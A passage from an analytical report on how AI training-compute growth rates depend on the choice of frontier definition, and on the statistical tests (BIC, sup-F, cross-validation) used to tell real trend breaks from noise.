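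When Sevilla and colleagues announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, AI researcher Stella Biderman, who posts as StellaAthena, objected to its separate category for large-scale models. She called the distinction suspicious and wrote that the team seemed to have taken a handful of the most expensive models each year and relabeled them. She asked why Turing NLG, GPT-J, GShard and Switch Transformers, all big language models, did not count as large-scale. She also suspected that a slightly different sample of papers could lead to wildly different conclusions.

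Sevilla replied that suspicion was reasonable but stood by the distinction. He argued that mixing the two groups would make compute appear to grow very fast until 2017 and then slow down. He thought this reading was defensible but explained the sudden jumps around 2016 less well. He described the selection of large-scale models as "half intuition and half convenience" and listed 13 models that could reasonably go in either group, including three of Biderman's four. The team later added a test with different thresholds to the paper, and the growth rates changed little. On the choice of papers, he said that varying which low-compute models they excluded had not changed the conclusions significantly.

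The threshold test answers only part of the objection. It shows that the large-scale models' growth rate does not depend much on where the threshold falls, but any cut through a single spread-out group would also produce an upper slice with a fairly stable slope. The number of large-scale models does not show whether there are two groups either. The team labelled 19 of its 79 models from 2016 to 2022 as large-scale, or 24%, close to the 22% that the threshold would select from a single lognormal group. A clear gap in size between the two groups would be better evidence, but a list of 13 borderline models suggests that there wasn't one.

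The jump in spending is harder to dismiss, because DeepMind's Go programs were far larger than anything before them. But a few very expensive projects by one company may not be the start of a lasting trend, and Sevilla and colleagues said they could not tell from outside whether these were a different category of project.

### What the rival rates predicted

Models released after the dispute allow a rough test of the competing rates. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 and that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ in March 2023. Starting from GPT-3, each doubling time implies a different size for the largest model of March 2023:

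| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Implied compute in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues, all models, 2012–2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 24 months | Lyzhov's minimum, 2018–2020 | 8 × 10²³ FLOP |

The rate for all models predicts GPT-4's estimated training compute almost exactly. OpenAI's rate gives a figure about 14 times too high, the large-scale rate gives one about 6 times too low, and a two-year doubling time gives one 25 times too low. The GPT-4 estimate is very uncertain, but a comparison with Google's Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI puts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, ranks the four rates in the same order.

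This result is a problem for the two-trend reading, because the large-scale trend was supposed to describe the flagship models but fit the next flagships worse than a line through the whole field. The two groups may still have been distinct between 2016 and 2022, but if so, the slower growth of the large-scale models did not last. A plausible explanation is that the Go programs had raised the starting level so far that later models needed several years to catch up.

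### Why faster growth can be a reason to expect less

OpenAI presented its finding as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post on the AI Impacts blog, argued that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had overestimated how much progress each increase produced and how long the growth could last.

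The first correction could be large, by OpenAI's own figures. Compute had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, or about 18 doublings, while Moore's law would have given a 7-fold increase, or fewer than three doublings. Someone who assumed that compute had followed Moore's law would therefore have thought each doubling delivered more than six times as much progress as it did.

On the second point, Garfinkel cited Carey's argument that the trend would run into physical and financial limits within a decade. OpenAI had put the world's hardware spending at about $1 trillion a year and concluded that absolute limits were far away. But at a constant price of compute, a doubling time of 3.4 months would have turned the roughly $5 million of hardware behind a top run in 2018 into $1 trillion's worth in about five years. Cheaper chips would have delayed that point somewhat.

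Garfinkel thought the pessimistic reading should be the default. He noted that in other fields, people usually take fast-rising research inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that new drugs arrive at a steady pace while research spending grows exponentially. He added that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, so they are little help in predicting future progress if the compute available to a typical talented researcher matters more.

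Garfinkel allowed one main exception. Someone might have independent grounds, such as an estimate of the human brain's computing power, for thinking that AI will become far more capable once compute passes a certain threshold. Faster growth would then mean reaching that threshold sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. He doubted that anyone could make every step of this argument convincing.

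When Sevilla and colleagues announced their slower growth rate, they suggested that readers should probably double the timelines in any analysis that relied on OpenAI's figure. That advice suits forecasts of when compute will reach a threshold, since slower growth reaches it later. For forecasts that extrapolate from past progress, Garfinkel's argument applies in reverse. Between September 2012 and February 2022, compute doubled about 20 times at the revised rate, rather than 33 times at OpenAI's, so each doubling must have contributed more to past progress than OpenAI's rate implied.

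## What growth rates do rival definitions of the frontier give?

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis reports growth under three selection rules applied to the same database and period, January 2010 to May 2024, so the differences between the results come from the rules.

| Models counted | Growth factor | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 4.1x a year | 3.7x to 4.6x | 5.9 months |
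| Running top ten | 5.3x a year | 4.9x to 5.7x | 5.0 months |
| Large-scale models (z-score of at least 0.76) | 3.7x a year | 3.4x to 4.0x | 6.4 months |

The interval for the running top ten does not overlap with either of the others. These intervals come from resampling the models, so they don't cover the larger uncertainty about which rule to use. Over five years, compute grows about 690-fold at 3.7x a year and about 4,200-fold at 5.3x a year.

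The estimated growth rate for all notable models has changed little as the database has grown. The 2022 estimate was 4.4x a year, based on 98 models, and the 2024 estimate was 4.1x, based on 333. On a later page, Epoch AI puts the rate at 4.4x again.

### What the change of rule did to the headline

The largest models grew 3.7x a year under the z-score rule, slower than the 4.1x for the field as a whole, but 5.3x a year under the top-ten rule that replaced it. Epoch AI preferred the new rule as simpler and more robust, acknowledged that the new trend was noticeably faster, and recommended "4-5x/year" as the summary of recent growth. Under the old rule, the natural summary would have been "about 4x". The upper end of the range has other support, including growth of 5.0x a year for the top language models since mid-2020.

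The top ten's faster growth need not mean that leading developers were scaling up faster than everyone else. A growing number of releases could also produce the gap between 5.3x and 4.1x, which is about 0.11 OOM a year, or 1.6 OOM over the whole period. The errors in Epoch AI's fit imply that notable models scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of about 1.8 OOM. The first ten models on a list that starts in 2010 enter the top ten automatically, so they are typical of their time. By 2023, 44 new notable models had a known training compute, according to Epoch AI's projection of model counts, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). If their compute were lognormal, the ten largest of 44 would be on average 1.3 standard deviations, or 2.3 OOM, above the typical model. The real upper tail is probably thinner, but the effect could be 0.7 OOM smaller and still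 account for the whole gap.

The choice of rule would have mattered even more to a forecaster working in mid-2020. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the running top ten. Extrapolating these rates from GPT-3 to March 2023 gives about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.5 times the lower prediction and less than a third of the higher one.

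### How many models count as the top

In an appendix, Epoch AI refitted the 2010–2024 trend using different values of N for the running top N. Growth ranged from 5.15x a year at N = 11 (a doubling time of 5.1 months) to 5.44x at N = 17 (4.9 months). The slope neither rises nor falls steadily as N increases, and the slowdown around 2018 appears at every N tested.

This is good evidence that choosing ten models over eight or fifteen makes no difference. It is weaker evidence for the result as a whole, because any model among the five largest at its release was also among the twenty largest. The fits therefore share many data points, along with any peculiarities in them. Varying N changes the growth factor by at most 0.3x, whereas switching to the z-score rule changes it by 1.6x.

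The test also leaves out the running maximum (N = 1). The appendix describes values of N from 1 to 20, but its results start at 5. A test would be most useful at N = 1, where one unusual model can have the most influence.

The model list behind Epoch AI's later page on notable models allows a rough estimate of growth in the running maximum of training compute. A line through the record-setting models on that list up to Google's PaLM in April 2022, plus GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra at their 2024 estimates, rises about 5.5x a year, close to the top-ten figure. But four of the records date from 2010, when runs of between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ FLOP were enough to set one. Without those four, the line rises about 4.6x a year, so the agreement between the running maximum and the running top ten depends partly on starting both in 2010.

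The same list shows how much a record series can depend on a single estimate. It gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's compute, whereas Lyzhov's 2021 comparison put the two within a factor of 1.5. At the new estimate, AlphaGo Zero no longer sets a record or keeps later models out of the series, which changes five of about two dozen entries. The same revision would change one entry in the list of all notable models and no more than a handful in the running top ten.

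### A second test, on the causes of growth

Epoch AI varied N again in a later study that split the growth of training compute into its causes. The study covers models released from 2018 onward that were in the top ten at release, excluding fine-tuned versions of existing base models. The training compute of these 63 models grew 4.17x a year (80% interval: 3.74x to 4.62x), nearly the same as the 4.2x that the 2024 analysis found for frontier models after 2018.

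Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to three of the four factors in the hardware method of estimating compute:

| Cause | Growth factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x a year | about 40% |
| Training time | 1.53x a year | about 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x a year | about 27% |

To get the shares, Epoch AI divided the logarithm of each growth factor by the sum of the three logarithms. It left out utilisation because only 22 models had an estimate, and those estimates suggested growth of 1.1x a year.

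The three factors multiply to about 3.65x a year, below the 4.17x measured directly. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to missing data, because developers disclose different details for different models and each trend rests on a different subset. Among models for which all three figures were known, the product grew 4.27x a year, not a statistically significant difference from the direct estimate. Whether developers publish chip counts therefore acts as another selection rule, and here it changed the result by about as much as a typical choice of definition does.

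Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the top 5, 10 and 15 models and found no significant differences in the overall slope. The breakdown of causes varied slightly more. Among the top five, the growing number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth instead of 40%, which suggests that the very largest runs relied more on bigger clusters. Another Epoch AI study, on the length of training runs, defines frontier language models as the top five at publication, so this difference matters when comparing the two studies.

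Starting in 2017 or 2019 instead of 2018 also made little difference, except that chip speed grew 1.6x a year from 2017 and 1.4x a year from 2018. But a one-year shift is a mild test, and starting in 2010 would include the faster growth of the early years.

### Moving the z-score threshold

The z-score rule has its own adjustable number. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that some models could reasonably fall on either side of the line, and they showed the effect of two lower thresholds on the models of 2016 to 2022:

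| Minimum z-score | Large-scale models | Their doubling time | Doubling time of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 6.7 months |

The three doubling times for large-scale models correspond to growth of 2.0x to 2.2x a year. They are statistically indistinguishable, since each has a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 22 months. The lower thresholds lengthen the doubling time because they add smaller models, which lower the end of the fitted line more than its start. Moving the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 halves the compute at the end of the line but reduces it by only a third at the start.

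Even with the threshold fixed at 0.76, the paper gives doubling times of 9.9, 10.3 and 10.7 months in different places, for samples of 16, 20 and 19 models respectively. Adding or removing a few models therefore changes the estimate about as much as moving the threshold from 0.76 to 0.60.

The period matters more than either. When Epoch AI applied the 0.76 threshold to the years from 2010 to May 2024, the training compute of large-scale models grew 3.7x a year, compared with 2.3x in its 2022 result for 2016 to 2022. Testing different thresholds on one short period could not have shown this, because all three versions of the sample start just after AlphaGo had raised the level of compute.

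### Counting only language models

Restricting the sample to one field changes the rate far more than adjusting N or the z-score. Epoch AI found that the compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 7.4x to 12.2x. This means compute doubled every 3.7 months, close to the rate OpenAI published in 2018 for the largest runs in all fields.

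A single line through the running top ten language models rises 10.0x a year, about the same as a single line through all language models. Both lines include the period, ending around mid-2020, when language models were catching up with the rest of the field.

The starting date also makes the line steeper by leaving out a high early point. Epoch AI began the series in June 2017 because it had only 21 earlier estimates for language models and because the Transformer, the design behind nearly all later ones, came out that month. That start excludes GNMT, Google's translation system of September 2016, which used far more compute than the original Transformer. No language model on Epoch AI's list used more compute than GNMT until Facebook's RoBERTa in July 2019.

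A longer period gives a slower rate. For 2009 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated separate doubling times for each field:

| Field | Models | Doubling time | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 5.7x a year |
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 4.0x a year |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | 6.3x a year |
| Other | 19 | 6.8 months | 3.4x a year |

Language also grew faster than vision on these figures, but by much less than the 9.5x rate implies. The estimate for games is nearly useless because its interval includes negative doubling times, meaning that compute fell over time in some resampled datasets. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that different games may be different fields, each with its own compute requirements.

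### Counting only one company

Epoch AI also fitted trends for three companies, using the models that were at some point among the ten largest of the company's own releases:

| Company | Start of series | Growth factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 | 5.3x a year | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 | 4.9x a year | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Meta AI | July 2015 | 7.1x a year | 4.8x to 10.1x |

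Epoch AI left out Anthropic because it was newer and had released fewer models. All three intervals include 5x a year, so the data do not show that any of these companies was scaling faster than the others. Meta's higher central figure may partly reflect a late start. Its July 2017 translation model used less than a hundredth as much compute as GNMT, which Google had released the year before.

Even within one company, the estimated growth rate depends on which models are included. For OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone, Epoch AI found growth of 10.9x a year, twice the rate for the company's top models. This estimate is based on five models and has a 90% interval of 4.0x to 62.6x.

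The interval is so wide because growth slowed sharply from one GPT model to the next. GPT-2 used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-1, which had come out less than nine months earlier. GPT-3 used about 160 times as much as GPT-2, after 15 months. GPT-4 used about 65 times as much as GPT-3, but it came nearly three years later, so growth over that step was only about 4.5x a year. A straight line averages the fast early growth with the much slower later growth, so Epoch AI thought a trend that slows over time would fit the flagships better. It also considered the wider sample more representative of the company.

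The wider sample also starts from a higher point. OpenAI's series begins in August 2017, when it released a bot that played the video game Dota 2. Epoch AI estimates that the bot used 33 times as much compute as GPT-1 did ten months later. The GPT series therefore overstates how quickly the company's largest projects grew, because it tracks a single product line that started small.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

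Definitions of the frontier affect model counts as well as growth rates. This matters in practice because some rules for AI developers apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed fixed thresholds like this one and how many would fall within a given distance of the largest run to date.

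Their median forecast is that 23 models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024 and that 165 will have done so by the end of 2028. Those totals are cumulative, while the forecasts for relative thresholds count only each year's new models. Converting the fixed-threshold totals to annual additions makes the two comparable:

| Year | New models above 10²⁵ FLOP | New models within one OOM of the largest run |
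|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 15 |

The column rises even though Kumar and Manning assume that total AI compute grows by a steady 4.1x a year. Based on data for 2017 to 2023, they also assume that models within one OOM of the largest receive about 90% of training compute and those in the next OOM down about 9%. A group with a tenth of the compute and models a tenth of the size contains the same number of models, so each OOM below the frontier holds about 15 new models a year. The frontier moves up by about 0.6 OOM a year, so the number of new models above the fixed threshold should grow by roughly nine each year, close to the forecast increases of eight to ten.

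The flat column also follows from the assumptions. In this model, the number of runs near the frontier depends on the largest run's share of the year's training compute. If that share is 5%, about 56 models can fall within one OOM of the largest run, and if it is 50%, about 5 can. Kumar and Manning draw the share from the same distribution in every year from 2025 to 2028, so the median count can't change much. The 90% interval for 2028 is 7 to 35 models.

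Past counts are better evidence and show the same contrast. According to Kumar and Manning, the number of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP rose from 2 to 54 between 2020 and 2023. The number within one order of magnitude of the largest run was 7, 19, 16 and 11 in successive years, with no clear trend.

The relative count is less stable in Epoch AI's projection. Epoch AI estimates that the number of new models with more than 10% of the largest run's compute has grown 11% a year since 2010, and extrapolates this to 11 models in 2030. But it describes the trend as weak, and its conservative scenario uses the historical median of 3 a year. It also projects about 80 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's median of 47 at the end of 2027.

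The difficulty lies partly in deciding what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts each new training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 make a single entry because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3. A regulator that counted every released variant would count more models.

Coverage also varies with distance from the frontier. Near the top, most models are notable, but even these are hard to count because developers disclose little. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP, partly by searching benchmark scores for models that might be large enough. For image and video generators, which lack standard benchmarks, it looked at user preferences and the developers' computing resources. At lower compute levels, most models are missing from the notable list. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models likely to be above 10²³ FLOP, of which only 84 were notable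 and had a specific compute estimate.

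## How can a real change of slope be told from noise?

A trend line that can bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because the bend can be set to zero. If the analyst can also choose where the line bends, the fit improves even when growth never changed, since some date will happen to separate a few low points from a few high ones. To establish a speed-up, the analyst therefore has to show that the bend improves the fit by more than it would if growth had been constant.

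### Four shapes for the trend

Let y be the logarithm of training compute, t the release date in years and T the date of a possible break. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI compared four shapes, which usually take these forms:

| Shape | Formula | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + b·t | a, b |
| Kink | y = a + b·t, plus d·(t − T) after T | a, b, d, T |
| Jump | y = a + b·t, plus c + d·(t − T) after T | a, b, c, d, T |
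| Hyperbolic growth | y = a − k·log₁₀(t₀ − t) | a, k, t₀ |

Here d is the change in slope, in OOM a year, and c is the one-off shift in level. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate keeps rising and becomes infinite at date t₀. With k = 1, compute doubles whenever the time left until t₀ halves. No real quantity can grow this way all the way to t₀, but the formula can describe a period in which growth speeds up without a clear turning point.

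Analysts usually fit each shape by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the points and the line. For a kink or a jump, they repeat the fit at every candidate date and keep the one with the smallest sum.

### Is the extra flexibility worth it?

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, combines the quality of the fit with a penalty for flexibility. For normally distributed errors, and leaving out a constant, it is

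BIC = n ln(S / n) + k ln n

where S is the sum of squared errors, n the number of models and k the number of estimated parameters. Lower is better, so an extra parameter is worth having only if it lowers the first term by more than ln n.

With Epoch AI's 333 notable models, each extra parameter adds about 5.8 (ln n) to the BIC. The single line had the lowest BIC, at 1,351.9, followed by hyperbolic growth (1,354.5), the kink (1,358.1) and the jump (1,361.3). The kink fit better than the line, lowering the BIC's first term by about 11.2, which corresponds to a cut of only about 3% in the squared errors.

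The margin depends on how many parameters a searched break date counts as. Epoch AI's published scores and p-values are consistent only if it counted three extra parameters for the kink and four for the jump, one more each than the formulas above suggest. With the formulas' count, the kink's BIC would be worse than the line's by 0.4 points instead of 6.2. A BIC gap converts into odds of roughly exp(gap / 2), so the odds in favour of the line would fall from about 22 to 1 to nearly even.

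The heavier penalty makes sense because picking the best of many possible break dates improves the fit to pure noise by more than adding an ordinary coefficient would. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, describe a modified BIC that counts a break date as three coefficients. Under that rule, the kink would trail by 12 points.

Bootstrapping shows roughly how much a result depends on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI drew 1,000 resamples of its data, refitted every shape to each and found that the kink had a lower BIC than the line in 42% of them, and the jump did in 46%. These percentages overstate the support for a break, because a resample contains some models two or three times and omits others, and the repeated points act as extra evidence for whatever bend happens to fit them. In the real data, the jump scored 9.5 points worse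 than the line, which is outside the 90% range from the resamples (13.1 points better to 9.0 points worse). This kind of resampling is better suited to putting an interval around a growth rate than to deciding whether a break exists.

Cross-validation measures how well each shape predicts models left out of the fit. Epoch AI divided its data into ten parts, fitted each shape to nine of them, measured the squared error on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been left out once. For notable models, the average error was 3.27 for both the line and the kink and 3.28 for the jump, so adding a break did not improve the predictions.

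BIC and cross-validation sometimes disagree. For Google DeepMind's largest models, BIC favoured a kink over the line by 26 points and a jump over the line by 34, but the average error on held-back models rose from 1.37 for the line to 1.42 for the kink and 1.50 for the jump. Epoch AI kept the single line, which seems right, because a break that describes the sample well but predicts held-back models worse probably fits a few unusual models. Cross-validation with random parts is still a lenient test, because the held-back models come from the same years as the others. A shape can predict them well and still forecast badly.

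### A date found in the data needs a stricter test

If an analyst knows the date of a possible change before looking at the data, the standard tool is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides, gives the statistic, which in the notation above is

F(T) = [(S₀ − S(T)) / q] ÷ [S(T) / (n − m)]

S₀ is the sum of squared errors without a break, S(T) is the sum with a break at T, q is the number of parameters that may change, and m is the number of coefficients in the model with the break. If only one parameter may change and it did not, F exceeds 3.84, the 5% critical value, in about 5% of large samples. An analyst who sees a larger F concludes that the parameter changed.

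The 5% false-positive rate holds only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. An analyst who computes F at every possible date and reports the largest value gives noise many chances to exceed 3.84. With 60 models and steady growth, the largest F will exceed 3.84 about a third of the time in the textbook case. Looking at a chart and then testing the date where the line seems to bend amounts to the same search. In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1988) argued that conventional significance levels overstated the evidence for a supposed break in the trend of post-war US output, because economists had picked the date after examining the data. He also argued that the evidence did not justify rejecting the hypothesis of no break.

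The remedy is to keep searching for the break date but raise the critical value. The test statistic, usually called sup-F, is the largest F over all candidate dates. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) derives its large-sample distribution. The usual tables don't apply, because if nothing changed there is no true break date to estimate. Andrews's 2003 correction to the paper gives a 5% critical value of 8.68 for one changing parameter when the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the sample. This is more than twice the value for a known date.

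That figure comes from simulation and is slightly low, partly because the simulation checked the statistic on a grid of dates and missed peaks between them. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, solved the problem numerically and got 8.86. The table sets their values beside the standard ones for a fixed date:

| Break date | One changing parameter | Two changing parameters |
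|---|---|---|
| Fixed beforehand | 3.84 | 5.99 |
| Searched, middle 50% of the sample | 8.04 | 10.96 |
| Searched, middle 70% | 8.86 | 11.87 |
| Searched, middle 90% | 9.90 | 13.01 |

(The second column refers to the statistic before division by the number of changing parameters.)

These values are only a guide for compute trends. Hansen notes that Andrews assumed explanatory variables with a stable distribution, but the explanatory variable in a compute trend is time, which only rises. For a kink, moving the date slightly changes the fitted line very little, so the search gives noise fewer separate chances to look like a break, and the critical value is lower. A standard approximation puts it at about 6.4 for evenly spaced models and a search over the middle 70%, which is still well above 3.84.

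By this standard, the kink in Epoch AI's notable models looks better supported than it did under BIC. The improvement of 11.2 is the likelihood-ratio form of the same statistic and exceeds every critical value in the one-parameter column. The two results can differ because the BIC penalty grows with the sample size and the critical value doesn't. Together, the results leave the question open, and Epoch AI wrote that it could not rule out an acceleration.

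Real data can also violate the assumptions behind a table of critical values. Hansen tested for a break in a forecasting model of quarterly US output from 1960 to 2011, and the largest test statistic was 27. The p-value from the table was 0.008, which is strong evidence of a break. When he instead simulated critical values from data with no break but with the same explanatory variables and pattern of errors, the p-value rose to 0.106.

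Boldea and Hall recommend always getting critical values by simulation. For a compute series, the analyst would fit a single line to all the models and multiply each model's deviation from the line by a random number with mean zero and variance one, such as a coin flip between +1 and −1. Adding the results back to the line gives a series with the real release dates and scatter but constant growth. The analyst then runs the whole break search on this series, repeats the process with new random numbers 400 or 1,000 times, and checks how often the simulated series give a statistic as large as the real one. Unlike ordinary resampling, this shows how often the search would find a break that strong if growth were constant.

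### Where ChatGPT's release date stands

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the date is an obvious candidate for a break in AI inputs. Although nobody computed the date from compute data, whether it counts as fixed beforehand depends on why the analyst chose to test it. An analyst who wrote down the hypothesis in late 2022, before any later models existed, could test it against 3.84. But one who saw growth pick up on a chart, looked for a nearby event and settled on ChatGPT has searched for a break date, even if only by eye.

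The right critical value for the second person depends on how many other dates they could have justified equally well. Suppose the Transformer paper, GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models would also have seemed plausible, making five candidates including the chosen date. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate among them and tests each at 1%, which raises the critical value from 3.84 to 6.63. This is somewhat too strict because tests at nearby dates tend to agree, but 3.84 is certainly too lenient. A firm economic reason for the date, such as the investment that followed ChatGPT's success, makes a break there more plausible but does not remove the need to correct for the search.

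Companies needed months to order chips and train larger models, so ChatGPT's release should not have affected compute immediately. An analyst who tries lags of 6, 12 and 18 months and reports the one that fits best is again searching the data for a breakpoint.

A significant result at a chosen date also does not prove that the change happened then. Boldea and Hall warn that it may reflect a change at some other date. This is a risk for the running top ten, whose growth slowed around 2018. Testing that series from 2010 for one change at ChatGPT's release would compare growth since the release with average growth before it, which combines the fast early years with the slower ones that followed.

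### More than one break

For series with several possible breaks, most economists use methods that Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published in 1998. The analyst tests no break against one, then one against two, and so on until a test finds no further break. Each test adds a chance of error, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each test when allowing up to five breaks.

A researcher who follows this sequence mechanically can miss real changes. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, note that tests for a single break have trouble detecting two breaks when the first and last periods are alike. For example, compute growth could speed up for two years and then return to its old rate. Casini and Perron recommend first testing the hypothesis of no breaks against any number of breaks up to a maximum, then estimating how many there are.

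Casini and Perron also mention that finding breaks one at a time can fail when the breaks are in a linear trend, a problem that bears directly on compute. In many other statistical models, an analyst can find the largest break, split the series there and look for the next one. With a linear trend, the analyst should estimate the breaks together. This is feasible because 60 AI models can form at most 1,830 different unbroken segments, and an algorithm can fit each segment once and look for the best combination.

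### How many models does a slope need?

A test that finds no speed-up means little if it had no realistic chance of finding one. For a straight line, the standard error of the slope is

standard error = scatter / (√n × standard deviation of the dates)

If the release dates are spread evenly over W years, their standard deviation is W / √12. For 60 models released over 18 months with a scatter of 1 OOM, the standard error of the slope is 1 × √12 / (1.5 × √60), or about 0.30 OOM a year. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, or 0.49 OOM a year, a factor of about three. Measured growth of 4x a year would therefore be compatible with true growth of 1.3x to 12x a year.

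| Models | Window | Scatter | Standard error (OOM a year) | 90% interval, factor each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 months | 1 OOM | 0.30 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 18 months | 0.5 OOM | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| 120 | 18 months | 1 OOM | 0.21 | 2.2 |
| 120 | 3 years | 1 OOM | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 18 months | 1.8 OOM | 0.54 | 7.6 |

The last row uses roughly the scatter of Epoch AI's notable models, whose interval for growth since February 2022 was similarly wide, at 1.5x to 11.8x a year. A longer window helps most. If models keep coming out at the same rate, doubling the window divides the standard error by 2.8, because it doubles both the number of models and the spread of their dates. A group such as the running top ten has less scatter but far fewer models. The formula also assumes independent errors, so it overstates how much several models from one developer's cluster reduce the standard error.

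The formula also gives the time an analyst must wait to detect a change in slope. Suppose 40 models come out each year with a scatter of 1 OOM, growth before the change was exactly 4x a year, and the analyst fixed the date of the change in advance. The analyst then needs about three years of data after the change for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8x a year at the 5% level. A rise to 6x takes a little over four years, and a rise to 5x takes more than six. Halving the scatter shortens each wait by more than a third.

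An analyst can assume a kink rather than a jump, which means the new line has to start where the old one ended. If the old trend is well known, this halves the standard error, but it is valid only if the level did not shift. Suppose compute doubled once at the start of the 18 months and then went on growing 4x a year. A kink fitted to those models would on average show growth of 8x a year. An analyst who reports a speed-up from a kink should therefore also fit a model that allows a jump, and accept the wider interval.

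Recent changes are the hardest to test. Hansen notes that sup-F tests have little power near the end of a sample, the period forecasters care about most. He describes another test, by Andrews, which measures how far the latest few observations depart from the trend and ranks that departure against those of equally long earlier stretches. A compute series from 2010 to May 2024 contains only nine or ten separate 18-month stretches, so even if the latest one shows the largest departure, that would happen by chance about one time in ten.

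### How close to the end may a break fall?

Epoch AI excluded any breakpoint that would leave fewer than ten models on one side. Without such a rule, the best-fitting breakpoint tends to fall just before or after a few extreme models, because a short line can fit them almost perfectly.

Ten models are too few to estimate a growth rate precisely when the scatter is large. In some of Epoch AI's resamples of notable models, the best break fell in October 2023, about seven months before the data ended. With ten models spread over seven months and a scatter of 1.8 orders of magnitude, the 90% interval for the growth rate extends by a factor of several hundred thousand in each direction. This is why the upper end of Epoch AI's interval for recent growth was about 107,000x a year for the kink and 160 million x a year for the jump.

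Hansen recommends excluding 15% of the sample at each end, or 50 models on each side in a set of 333. This makes the estimated slopes much steadier, but the search cannot find a break in roughly the last year of releases. Allowing later breaks raises the critical value, as the table of searched dates shows. An analyst who wants to test for a break in the last year needs to either fix the date in advance or wait for more releases.

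Hansen also suggests plotting the sum of squared errors against the candidate break date. A sharp V means the date can be estimated precisely. In his example, the plot for the variance of US output growth had a sharp V in 1983, while the plot for the forecasting model itself had an indistinct minimum in 1980, which he considered consistent with a weak break or none.

### Predicting models that came later

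Another way to check a trend is to fit it to early data and compare its predictions with later models. Epoch AI's two growth rates from before GPT-3, 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the running top ten, gave one forecast above its estimate for GPT-4 and one below it.

The forecasts are further apart for Gemini Ultra (December 2023), which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower rate gives about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, too low by a factor of nearly three, and the higher one gives 2.7 × 10²⁶, too high by a factor of more than five.

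Epoch AI called this range reasonably consistent with the two models, which is fair, since actual growth fell between the two forecasts. But neither forecast's 90% interval contained the actual rate, which from GPT-3 was about 4.5x a year to GPT-4 and 4.3x to Gemini Ultra. The interval for notable models ended at 3.8x a year, and the one for the top ten started at 5.9x. Resampling intervals don't account for the choice of definition or the chance that growth will change. Error in the GPT-4 estimate may also explain some of the gap.

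Epoch AI also showed that extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4x to 5x a year gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, close to its estimates of their training compute. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because Epoch AI derived that rate from data that included both models. An out-of-sample check has to use a growth rate, frontier definition and starting model chosen before the later results were known. Choosing even one of these after seeing those results makes the prediction look more accurate than it was.

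### Good practice: the 2026 study of capabilities

In April 2026, Epoch AI used many of these safeguards to test whether growth in AI capabilities had sped up since 2023. It studied four measures: its own capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on the machine learning benchmark WeirdML, and the research organisation METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

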